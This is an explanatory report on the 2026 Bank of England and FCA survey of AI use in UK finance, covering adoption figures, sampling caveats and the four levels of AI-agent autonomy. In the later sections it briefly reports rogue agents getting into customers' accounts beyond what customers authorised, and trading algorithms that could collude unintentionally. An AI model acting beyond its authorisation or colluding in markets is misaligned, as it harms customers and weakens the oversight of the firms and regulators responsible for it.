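# The 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey of artificial intelligence in UK financial services

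## What is the survey, and who answered it?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the results of their fourth survey of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning in UK finance on 26 October 2026, as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among those that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which can plan and take steps towards a goal with some independence, but only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated most important to their business. Among respondents, 57% rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale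 as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years.

### The regulators and their reasons for asking

The Bank of England is the UK's central bank. It sets interest rates, oversees the stability of the financial system, and supervises market infrastructure such as clearing houses and payment systems. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises individual banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms, mainly to check that each could survive heavy losses. The FCA, a separate body, regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It also oversees the financial soundness of the many firms outside the PRA's remit. Both regulate high-street banks. For example, the PRA checks whether a bank holds enough capital, and the FCA checks whether it sells mortgages fairly.

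The Bank of England's report on the previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), lists three things that AI could put at risk: the soundness of individual firms, the fair treatment of their customers, and financial stability. These closely match the three remits. Suppose a lender uses a model that misjudges which borrowers will repay. The lender may lose money, which concerns the PRA, and may turn away people it should have accepted, which concerns the FCA. If many lenders rent the same model from the same supplier, they all make the same mistake together, which concerns the Bank.

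The regulators began collecting data in 2019 because they were worried that existing risks could grow if firms' governance and controls fell behind the technology, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services*. The FCA also wanted the answers to help show where policy questions needed settling. By 2026 the survey had become a regular commitment. The Bank and the PRA listed the next edition among their plans for the year in a letter to the chancellor of the exchequer, in which they also made AI a supervisory priority, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Members of Parliament were also pressing the regulators. In January the Treasury Committee had published a report on whether they were doing enough about the risks, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported.

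Officials also hear about AI from firms directly. In its summary of roundtables on AI, the Bank of England (2026) recorded complaints that contract talks with AI suppliers dragged on because suppliers differed in how well they knew the rules that bind regulated firms. A survey can show how many firms have this problem, which a roundtable cannot.

### The rules that already apply

Neither regulator has a separate rulebook for AI, and the FCA does not plan to write one. It restated this in 2026 when it opened its AI Input Zone, an online questionnaire about AI use and regulatory uncertainty that was separate from the survey and closed in June. According to TradeInformer's *FCA opens AI Input Zone survey as part of broader industry engagement* (2026), the FCA intends to rely on existing frameworks, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime and the Consumer Duty.

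Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a regulated firm has written responsibilities, and a regulator can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. If an AI tool causes a breach in the lending department, the manager responsible for lending cannot blame the software. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether those customers deal with a call centre or a chatbot.

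Rules on operational resilience, which cover breakdowns, require a firm to identify its important business services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Wraight (2026) pointed out in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that regulated firms remain responsible for their own checks, risk management and contingency planning when they buy from others.

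Data protection law also applies, and in 2024 firms found it the most constraining regulation. In the Bank of England's report for that year, 23% of firms called data protection and privacy a large constraint on their use of AI, and another 29% called it a medium one. For the Consumer Duty and the FCA's other conduct rules, the figures were 5% and 21%.

### Four editions, four samples

For the first survey, in 2019, the regulators wrote to almost 300 firms and received 106 responses. They asked about machine learning, which they treated as a branch of AI in which programs fit a model to data or find patterns in it without a person spelling out each rule. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the regulators called their findings a "snapshot" and their sample "skewed somewhat towards larger firms", and that 181 firms had chosen not to take part. Connolly, in *Bank of England finds two-thirds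 of industry using machine learning*, reported that the regulators acknowledged the responses were unlikely to be statistically representative of the industry.

The second survey, published in October 2022 and again called *Machine learning in UK financial services*, was smaller. The regulators wrote to 168 firms and 71 replied, according to The Stack, a technology news site. That is a response rate of about 42%, compared with roughly 37% in 2019. The share of respondents using or developing machine learning rose from 67% to 72%, but IBS Intelligence passed on a warning that the two samples differed in size and make-up.

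In 2024 the regulators changed the title from machine learning to artificial intelligence and added questions on generative AI, which had spread since the previous edition. They received 118 responses. The 2026 edition also covered agents. Its announcement listed foundation models, generative AI and "agentic AI" among the subjects, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), which passed the announcement on to clients of the law firm Burges Salmon.

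The 2026 survey drew 196 responses, far more than any earlier edition. But only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. The other 91 answered part of it. For questions found only in the full questionnaire, the 2026 sample is therefore about as large as the 2019 sample and slightly smaller than the 2024 sample.

### How the 2026 sample came about

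The regulators launched the survey in July 2026 and closed it on the 31st, so firms had less than a month to respond. The results describe the summer of 2026, about three months before publication. Taking part was voluntary, but Berchem encouraged all firms to complete the questionnaire and gave a public link to it.

The survey's response rate cannot be calculated because it used an open link, which lawyers and trade bodies can pass around. The 196 responses could represent a large or a small share of the firms that knew about the survey. In 2019 and 2022, the regulators wrote to a known number of firms, so readers could work out how many had declined. The regulators may also have approached some firms directly this time. In 2024 they thanked "the supervisors of surveyed firms" for their support, which suggests that the officials who deal with those firms day to day helped with the survey.

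Firms chose whether to answer. Those with large AI programmes had more to report and staff who could report it, so they were probably more likely to respond than, for example, a small broker with no AI. The survey therefore probably overstates adoption in the sector, though nobody can say by how much without knowing about the firms that didn't answer.

DIGIT described the 2026 respondents as banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers of financial services. The regulators' 2024 classification gives a fuller idea of the range. It had six groups:

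- UK banks, including building societies
- international banks, which answered for their UK operations only
- insurers
- non-bank lenders, including credit brokers
- investment and capital markets firms, from fund managers to stockbrokers
- market infrastructure, payments and other firms, such as exchanges and credit reference agencies

UK banks supplied 50 of the 118 responses that year, insurers 19 and international banks 18. The other three groups together supplied 31, although they include a very large number of the firms that the FCA regulates.

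The headline figure can change with the mix of respondents, even if no firm changes what it does. In 2024, 95% of responding insurers used AI, compared with 57% of the market infrastructure group. A sample split equally between the two would show 76% adoption, while one with three-quarters insurers would show almost 86%. The real samples differ in less simple ways, but the effect is similar. This is why the regulators cautioned, as DIGIT reported, that differences in respondents and in the survey's scope limit direct comparison between years. They also presented the results as evidence about the participating firms, not as a comprehensive assessment.

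Another weakness is that the data are self-reported. Firms counted their own systems, rated the importance of those systems and described their own safeguards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed this out in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report, and also described the sample as fairly small. In 2024 the regulators published only anonymous, aggregated results, so a firm could not improve its public reputation by giving flattering answers. But the answers still go to the firm's regulator, which probably influences how firms describe their controls. Counts of systems are less prone to this bias, but firms may miss some systems because AI often comes inside software bought for another purpose. In 2024 respondents placed such "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most.

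### What the terms cover

The definitions below come mainly from the 2024 edition. The 2026 results use the same categories for importance and outside supply, so the 2024 definitions are still the best guide to what firms were counting.

The regulators define artificial intelligence as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines", including computer systems that can learn, make decisions, solve problems or do other tasks that once needed a person. This definition is broad enough to include statistical methods that banks have long used to score loans and spot fraud. One of these, gradient boosting, was the most common type of model in 2024, at 32% of all applications. It adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, came second with 10%, and some firms included linear models, which are close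 to textbook statistics. A firm that "uses AI" in this survey may therefore have anything from one fraud filter to a companywide assistant and many agents.

An AI system is a single application of AI in a firm, such as a tool that flags suspicious card payments. The regulators called this a "use case" in 2024, but the term in coverage of the 2026 results is "system". Each system counts once, however many people use it.

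Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content. A foundation model is a large model that a developer has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The two categories overlap heavily, and the language model behind a writing assistant belongs to both, but a bank can also adapt a foundation model to a task that generates no content, such as sorting incoming complaints by topic. Foundation models accounted for 17% of AI applications in 2024, and generative AI accounted for 56% of AI systems in 2026. Generative AI has very likely grown a great deal, but its growth rate cannot be calculated from these two figures because they measure different things.

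Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters: low, medium or high. In 2024 the regulators asked firms to consider quantities, such as the money at stake or the number of customers a model affects, along with the model's purpose, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. Because the rating measures importance to the individual firm, it does not capture risk to the wider financial system. A pricing model that could bankrupt a small insurer deserves a high rating there, even though its failure would have little effect on the financial system. A general assistant rated low at each of a hundred banks could cause more disruption if it failed at all of them at once.

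A third-party system is one where an outside supplier carries out most of the development or deployment. A finished fraud detector that a bank buys is a third-party system. But if a bank's own engineers build and run a tool on top of a technology company's language model, the bank could reasonably count it as internal, even though the tool would stop working if the company switched the model off. The share of third-party systems therefore understates how many systems depend on an outside supplier in some way.

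### Percentages of three different things

Figures from the survey can be shares of firms, AI systems or supplier relationships. Press reports often put them side by side, and readers can easily mistake one kind for another.

Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% (84 firms) have AI agents. DIGIT attributed the 86% using AI to the wider survey, which suggests it is a share of all 196 firms. Both figures count every firm equally, so the largest bank in the country has the same weight as a small building society. Each of the 105 firms accounts for almost one percentage point, so the 2% with broadly autonomous agents is about two firms.

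That 2% is a share of firms, whereas the 2% the regulators reported in 2024 was the share of AI applications that made decisions fully autonomously. The matching figures therefore don't show that nothing has changed. Two firms out of 105 is 2% whether each runs one such agent or fifty. The two measures are confused in the Bank of England's 2024 report, where the caption to the chart on automated decisions gives percentages of firms and the text beside it gives the same figures as percentages of use cases.

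The 56% for generative AI is a share of all systems in the survey, so it measures neither the share of firms that use generative AI nor the share of a typical firm's systems that are generative. The heaviest users dominate the count. Wraight reported that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. In a hypothetical case where generative AI made up 90% of the systems at those ten firms and 30% everywhere else, the overall share would still be 56%. The overall figure can therefore differ widely from the share at an ordinary firm. The 53% for third-party supply covers only systems with a high materiality rating, about 7% of the total.

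According to DIGIT, the three largest providers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported in that category. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to name its top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data, then calculated the share of all mentions that went to the three most frequently named. Under that method, every mention counts equally, however much the firm spends with the supplier, so the 79% is not the three providers' share of spending or the share of AI systems that run on their machines.

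The share of firms that depend on the big three could well be higher than the big three's share of relationships. If ten firms each named one of the big three and one smaller company, the big three would have half of the relationships, but all ten firms would be their customers.

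## How many firms use AI, and for what?

In 2026, 86% of responding firms were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The better-known 2022 figure of 72% includes another 14% of firms that were not yet using AI. The 86% is probably a share of all 196 respondents, or about 169 firms, but it could also be 90 of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

### Did adoption really rise?

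If both samples were random draws from the industry, the rise in AI use from 75% of 118 firms in 2024 to 86% of 196 firms in 2026 would be 11 percentage points, plus or minus about 9 at the 95% confidence level. Chance alone would then be an unlikely explanation. The margin is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂, where p is the share of firms using AI and n is the number of firms. Here the standard error is 4.7 points. If the 86% refers to only 105 firms, the margin widens to about 10 points and the rise is only just distinguishable from chance.

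But neither sample was random, and part of the rise could come from a change in the mix of sectors. In 2024, insurers and international banks made up 37 of the 118 respondents, and about 95% of them used AI. The share among the other 81 firms works out at about 66%. If both rates had stayed the same, insurers and international banks would have had to grow from 31% of the sample to 70% to lift the total to 86%. That would be a very large change, but growing to half of the sample would have lifted the total to 80%.

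Firms' willingness to answer could matter more. Suppose 70% of all firms used AI in both years. If users were 1.3 times as likely as non-users to respond in 2024, they would make up 75% of that year's sample. If they were 2.6 times as likely in 2026, they would make up 86%. The survey would then show the whole 11-point rise even though the share of firms using AI had not changed. The bias could also run the other way. The open link may have drawn in small firms that the regulators had never approached before, in which case adoption would have risen by more than 11 points.

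A government survey of the whole economy provides better evidence of a real rise. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 UK businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32% used at least one AI technology, double the 16% of a year earlier. With adoption rising that fast across the economy, it very probably rose in finance too, but how much it rose among regulated firms is unknown.

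### Why other surveys give other figures

In the headline *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, Jakubowski (2026) applied the 86% figure to UK financial firms in general. The government survey's figure for finance was only 39%, according to an analysis by the lettings company Dwelly, reported by Ingham.

Firm size explains part of the gap. Most businesses are small, so a representative sample contains many small ones, and a two-person mortgage broker counts as much as a bank. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a government document, made this point about the previous pair of surveys, in which the government found 21% adoption in finance and real estate and the regulators found 75%. But size cannot explain the whole gap, because only 52% of larger firms across the economy used AI in the 2026 government survey.

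Wording probably explains some of the remaining difference between the surveys. The regulators count older statistical models as AI, but a manager asked about "AI technology" in a telephone survey may think of chatbots and overlook fraud filters. The government's interviewers also rang firms with no particular interest in AI, whereas the regulators relied on firms to come forward. Finally, the regulators' survey closed about three months after the last government interview, which would account for about four percentage points if AI use grew at the economy-wide pace of 16 points a year.

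Official statistics can't resolve the disagreement because the Office for National Statistics (ONS) excludes finance and insurance from its regular survey of business conditions, as it explained in reply to a freedom of information request (ONS, 2026).

Finastra, which sells software to financial institutions, found in its annual survey that all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*. Across all the institutions it surveyed, 2% reported no AI use, according to Financial IT's *AI Tipping Point Reached* (2026). Any AI use is a very low bar, since an institution with one small trial might well count itself as a user. Finastra also has a commercial interest in showing that AI is everywhere, and its respondents probably resemble its customers more than they resemble small brokers.

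*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), covers the whole world, and its survey respondents included financial authorities. Its totals combine countries with very different financial systems, so they cannot be used to check a UK figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives across all industries in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of firms actively used AI. That is more than twice the government's 32%, though both surveys cover whole economies and date from about the same time. This gap suggests that an adoption rate can differ by tens of percentage points depending on which firms are surveyed and what they are asked.

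The 86% figure is believable for larger banks and insurers, and may even be low, since about 95% of responding insurers and international banks already used AI in 2024. The government's figure of 39% is probably more accurate for the many small brokers and advisers that the FCA regulates.

### The number of systems at least doubled

The adoption rate does not measure growth in AI use within firms that already use it. Wraight reported that firms gave about 7% of their systems a high materiality rating in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, even though the number of such systems rose. The total number of systems therefore grew to roughly 2.3 times its 2024 level or more. For example, if firms reported 1,000 systems in 2024, 160 of them were highly material. In 2026 more than 160 systems made up 7% of the total, so the total was more than 160 ÷ 0.07, or about 2,290. Because the published percentages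 are rounded, the true minimum could be between 2.1 and 2.5 times the 2024 level.

Much of this growth may come from the larger sample. About 89 respondents used AI in 2024, and about 169 did in 2026. If all of them counted their systems, the average AI user had at least 20% more systems in 2026 than in 2024. It may also have had fewer highly material systems, with little more than half as many if their total number rose only slightly. If only the firms that completed the full questionnaire counted their systems, the number of AI users included in the total hardly changed, and the average number of systems per user more than doubled.

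Two or three large banks could also account for much of the increase in systems since 2024, if they answered in only one of the two years or began to count every small tool separately. Without the ten firms that held 43% of all systems in 2026, the total would have grown at least 1.3-fold instead of at least 2.3-fold.

### A few heavy users, and forecasts that mostly ran ahead

The top ten AI users had on average about 12 times as many systems as the others, assuming all 169 or so users counted their systems. Use was already uneven in 2024, when the median AI user had nine systems, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones, according to the Bank of England.

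In 2024 the regulators also asked firms what they expected in three years' time. The 2026 survey, about two years later, is an early test of those expectations.

| | 2024 | Expected within three years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| Median number of systems | 9 | 21 | Probably just over 10 |
| Firms with ten or fewer systems | 56% | 31% | Almost half |

The 2026 median is an inference. If almost half of firms have ten or fewer systems, the firm in the middle has at least 11, and probably not many more.

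Adoption reached the expected level a year early, but the number of systems at a typical firm seems to have grown more slowly than firms expected. If the changes had been linear, the median firm would have had 17 systems by the summer of 2026, and about 39% of firms would have had ten or fewer.

The figures in the last row of the table may not be comparable. The 56% for 2024 covers only firms that used AI, while Wraight's "almost half" may cover every respondent, including about 27 firms with no AI. If so, excluding those firms leaves about 40% of AI users with ten or fewer systems, which is almost exactly on the straight line. The median among users would also be higher than the table suggests. Whether the forecasts were too high or about right therefore depends on which firms the regulators counted.

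Under the first reading, the typical firm added only a few systems while the total more than doubled, so most of the new systems belong to firms that have many.

### Most new systems serve the firm itself

Operations and IT, which keeps a firm's own processes and computers running, accounted for about 31% of AI systems in 2026, up from 22% in 2024. No other area had more than 11%. In 2024 the next largest were retail banking with 11% and general insurance with 10%. Because the total number of systems also grew, these shares imply that the number in operations and IT more than tripled, while the number in all other areas combined at least roughly doubled.

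Counting firms gives similar results. In 2024 the most common use was improving internal processes, at 41% of respondents, followed by cybersecurity at 37% and fraud detection at 33%. Firms expected the use of AI in customer support, including chatbots, to grow most, with another 36% planning to adopt it within three years.

Generative AI probably explains much of the shift towards internal work. It made up 56% of systems in 2026, and tools that draft text, summarise documents or write code are useful in any back office. The 2024 figure of 17% for foundation models is not a reliable baseline for measuring its growth, because the categories differ and firms may not have known what kind of model was inside the tools they bought. In 2024 they classed only 10% of their systems as transformers, although most foundation models are transformers.

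Even so, firms appear to have kept their older kinds of AI, such as credit models and fraud filters, and added generative tools for writing and coding. The total number of systems grew so much that the 44% that were not generative AI in 2026 roughly equalled all the systems firms reported in 2024.

These additions help to explain why the share of highly material systems fell, but the change in mix doesn't account for the whole fall. In 2024, firms rated 12% of foundation models as highly material, which implies about 17% for all other systems. If generative systems had stayed at 12% and all others at 17%, a 56% share for generative AI would have lowered the overall figure only from 16% to 14%, but firms reported 7%. So either the newer systems matter less to firms than earlier ones of the same type, firms have become stricter in their ratings, or the new respondents rate differently. The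 first explanation is the most natural, because firms tend to apply a new technology first where mistakes do little harm. Once a bank has paid for a language model, it also costs little to add another small internal tool.

### What firms gain from it

In 2024 the regulators asked firms to rate the benefits of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Firms gave the highest ratings to data analysis, combating money laundering and fraud, and cybersecurity. On average, they rated the benefits slightly below the middle of the scale and expected them to rise slightly above it within three years. They expected the largest gains in operational efficiency, productivity and costs. Since then, the use of AI in operations and IT has grown, which is consistent with that expectation.

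It is harder to tell whether firms have achieved the savings, and the most recent evidence covers the whole economy rather than finance specifically. Half of the AI users in the government's 2026 survey reported modest productivity gains. Costs had fallen for 24% and risen for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate financial effect, according to Ingham.

Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect, with nine in ten executives reporting that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The results differ partly because the government figures cover only businesses that use AI, while many of the executives' firms do not. The executives were also asked about effects on the whole firm, which are harder to produce. A team can save hours on paperwork without raising the firm's overall output per worker.

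The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

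## What are AI agents allowed to do?

Most of the generative tools firms have added since 2024 produce something for a person to use, such as a summary or a draft letter, whereas an AI agent can take steps towards a goal itself. If a customer complains about a fee, a writing tool can draft the reply, but an agent could also look up the account, work out a refund, pay it and send the letter. The firm's permissions determine how much of this the agent can do without human approval.

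### Four levels of autonomy

The regulators' questionnaire distinguished four levels of autonomy. The table shows the shares DIGIT reported for the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The examples are hypothetical.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example in a bank | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Gather information and advise a person, who decides | Reads a small company's accounts and recommends whether to lend to it | 80% |
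| Action within set rules | Act alone in situations the firm has defined beforehand | Refunds a late fee of up to £25 if the customer has had no other refund that year | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Act with more freedom, but get human approval for certain actions | Investigates a suspicious payment, then asks a member of staff before freezing the account | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | Moves the bank's spare cash between accounts overnight, for staff to review in the morning | 2% |

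The shares add up to 150% because one firm can have agents at several levels. They correspond to about 84, 48, 23 and 2 firms. Since 84 firms have agents of any kind, all of them seem to use agents for decision support. At least 48 of the 84, or 57%, also let an agent act within set rules. Between 11 and 36 firms use agents only for decision support, depending on how many firms are at more than one of the other three levels.

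DIGIT concluded that most deployments support human decisions rather than replace them. That may be true, but shares of firms cannot show it, because a bank with one advisory agent and 200 agents that act within set rules counts once at each level.

A higher level of autonomy is not always riskier. An agent with conditional autonomy has to ask before taking certain actions, while one that follows set rules could send 10,000 wrong letters before anyone reads one. The Swiss bank UBS uses conditional autonomy. Its agents can execute a trade or transfer money once a financial adviser approves the transaction, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026).

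Another 14% of the 105 firms planned to introduce agents within 12 months. If they all do so, about six of the 105 will have none by summer 2027. The 80% is probably too high for all respondents, because firms without agents had less reason to complete the long questionnaire. The share among all 196 respondents would be 43% if none of the other 91 firms had agents, and it cannot exceed the share that use AI at all, which is probably 86%.

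### Mostly office work and coding

The most common types of agent help staff with general office work or write code. Only 16% of firms (about 17) used agents for automated customer communications, but 34% (about 36) either did so or planned to in the coming year. Even counting such plans, the share was at most 9% each for executing trades, starting payments and approving outcomes for customers, such as a loan or an insurance claim.

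This order makes sense if firms start where they can catch and undo mistakes. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone relies on it and can restore the old version if it fails, but a bank that has sent money to the wrong account may never get it back.

The 9% limit applies to each of the three sensitive activities separately, so up to about 27% of firms could expect to use agents for at least one of them if no firm expected to use them for more than one. The percentages are also shares of all firms, including those with no use for such an agent, such as a small building society without a trading desk. If only 35 of the 105 firms traded in financial markets, nine firms with trading agents would be about a quarter of those 35.

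An agent that executes trades doesn't necessarily decide which trades to make. The agents at UBS place orders that a person has already approved, so a firm with similar agents could be among the 9% without doing any autonomous trading.

### How reliable is the 2%?

If the 105 firms were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with broadly autonomous agents would run from roughly 0.2% to 7%. If the true share were near 7%, only about one sample in 40 of this size would contain two or fewer such firms. The 80% figure for firms with any agents has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two figures, but the true share of firms with broadly autonomous agents could be three times the share in the survey.

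The true range is wider because the sample was not random. The 2% may also be too low, because a compliance department may hesitate to tell a regulator that an agent works almost unsupervised, or may not know about every agent that staff have set up.

The regulators' 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 can't show whether autonomy has risen or fallen, because they measure different things. The 2024 figure was the share of AI applications, of every kind, that made fully autonomous decisions, while the 2026 figure is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents. A fraud filter that blocks card payments makes decisions without a person, but it isn't an agent because it has only one job and doesn't plan. A bank could have used several such filters in both years and had no broadly autonomous agent in 2026, so the 2026 figure leaves out many decisions that computers already make alone.

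### Who decides on trades

According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide on trades by itself. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. All four firms are large and American, so their policies are better evidence about large trading firms than about a typical UK respondent.

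Public statements from Citadel are consistent with this. The firm encourages its company research teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, not to have it develop investment theses on its own, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Some Citadel teams have nevertheless built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently. Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management similarly said that agents would have no autonomy over portfolios, Almazora reported. At Man Group, a London-based fund manager, a system called AlphaGPT drafts the reasoning behind trades and looks for oddities in data, according to McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*.

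Bridgewater's chief executive has said that the firm's technology generates "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do", according to AI Street's *Citadel reveals AI assistant*. Alpha is the part of an investment return not explained by movements in the wider market. If the technology's returns are unrelated to those of the staff, it is probably supplying its own investment ideas, even if a person approves each trade. People's influence can therefore range from a great deal to very little where AI is banned from deciding alone.

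JPMorgan has tested agents that make investment choices, but only on past data. A research note in July described eight agents that classify the state of the economy and markets and then shift money between assets. Over roughly two decades of data, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points of return a year. The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These models may have learned from their training text how markets performed in those decades, so the test could overstate how well the agents would do with real money.

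For decades, computers have traded without a person approving each order, but an ordinary trading algorithm differs from an agent. When a fund wants to sell a million shares without pushing the price down, for example, people choose the shares, the amount, the deadline and the limits, and a program splits the sale into small orders according to a formula. An agent might receive a goal, such as protecting the fund against a fall in the oil price, and decide what to read, what to trade and when. It may also act differently when given the same instruction twice. A firm can test a formula on many possible inputs, but it cannot list everything an agent might do. Because of these differences, a firm could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents even if its algorithms place most of its orders.

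Some algorithms learn from experience, as an AI agent might, but have a much narrower job. Reinforcement learning programs, for example, improve by trial and error, guided by a reward such as profit. The US markets regulator approved a trading system of this kind at the Nasdaq stock exchange, according to the researcher Winston Wei Dou in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*. Goldstein (2026) warns that such algorithms could collude without anyone intending it. A firm with one would have to judge for itself whether it counted as an agent in the survey.

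Many traders expect to keep their role. They think agentic traders are a long way off, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). They know the work well but have an obvious interest in the answer. A separate survey of capital markets firms also found that AI autonomy remained limited, although nearly half had generative AI in production (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*).

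### Why other surveys find more autonomy

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit for cloud and AI security, found a much higher rate of autonomy. Its *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) reports that 62% of surveyed financial organisations had deployed agents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, of those with agents, 93% had given them some level of autonomy.

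Most of the difference between 93% and 2% comes from the word "some". In the UK survey, anything above decision support could count as some autonomy. By that definition, between 57% and 87% of UK firms with agents have given them some autonomy, depending on how much the levels overlap. If decision support also counts, the figure is 100%, because an agent has some independence by definition. The two surveys may therefore describe quite similar practices.

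The Alliance surveyed 340 IT and security professionals worldwide between January and March 2026, while the UK regulators collected answers from firms in July. Anjuna, which sells security and governance technology for autonomous software, commissioned the Alliance's survey and benefits if financial firms worry about agents.

The worldwide Cambridge survey measured how far firms had progressed with agents. Over half were experimenting with them, but only about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. The law firm thought that most of the 21% were probably fintechs (technology companies that provide financial services), whose products have built-in rules and risk limits. In the UK survey, by contrast, a bank with one coding agent in use counts fully towards the 80%. In the US, a KPMG survey in June found that 51% of banks were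 piloting agents, according to Almazora.

The definition of an agent matters just as much for figures on customer communications. FF News reported on research in which 43% of respondents said their organisation used agents for this purpose, compared with 16% in the regulators' survey. That research gave a chatbot as its example of an agent, and many chatbots only answer questions.

The FCA itself uses two scales of agent autonomy. *The Mills Review*, its review of AI in retail finance, uses five levels from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Berchem explains that the essay defines each level by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in when the agent gets stuck or needs permission for an important action, much as in the survey's conditional autonomy. An observer can only watch the agent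 or switch it off. The survey's broad autonomy is less extreme because it allows limited human involvement while the agent works. Even the two firms that reported broad autonomy may therefore have no agent at the top of the Mills Review's scale.

### Why firms hold back

Banks limit what agents can do partly because they must be able to tell who authorised an action. In October 2026, after reports that rogue agents had got into customers' accounts, several of the largest US banks restricted or blocked agents from outside companies. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that the banks could not reliably distinguish what a customer had authorised from what an agent was doing on its own. These restrictions apply to agents that customers bring to the bank. The UK survey's questions on firms' own deployments did not cover such agents.

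A bank has far more control over its own agents. At the US bank BNY, "digital employees" have their own logins and a human manager who trains them and checks their work. BNY can therefore trace each action to a particular agent and a responsible person. No bank can yet do this for a stranger's agent.

What an agent is allowed to do also depends on the possible loss. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026) that Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to help authorise transfers out of an account. Charles Schwab, a large US broker, plans to let outside AI models read account balances and investment research but not transfer money, so an agent with those permissions could not empty an account even if it could plan freely.

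Agents are also harder to test than ordinary software. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, told Daly that conventional tests examine individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With an agent, auditors must test the whole sequence of actions, including unexpected paths. He also recommended that firms reassess their controls whenever they update the model, change its instructions, connect a new tool or widen its mandate. According to Hedgeweek, a partner at Bridgewater said that ensuring autonomous agents do not expose the firm to security or operational risks is an unresolved challenge.

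Errors do more damage when agents act quickly. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, named the ability to act "at pace" as a main source of new risk. Agents at many firms could also make market swings worse by reacting to the same information. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this danger in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

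Senior managers in the UK also have a personal reason for caution, because they must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. Berchem reports that the Mills Review found this regime comes under strain when people act as approvers, because effective oversight becomes difficult. People who approve an agent's requests all day may stop reading them. If conditional autonomy is roughly equivalent to the approver level, 22% of firms have already reached the point where the strain begins.

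### The case for more autonomy

An agent that must wait for a person works only as fast as that person. Morgan's *Tale of two halves* reports that Ken Griffin, Citadel's chief executive, has said agents at his firm do in hours or days what employees with PhDs do in weeks or months. If each result then waits a week for approval, much of the time saved is lost.

The argument for letting agents act on their own is much stronger for blocking payments than for sending them. Money lost to fraud may be gone within minutes, so an agent that can stop a payment immediately may protect a customer better than one that puts the case in a queue. A wrongly blocked payment is a nuisance, but the bank can release it later. Agents already detect fraud in real time in live contact centres, according to the trade association techUK in *Agents of Change* (2026).

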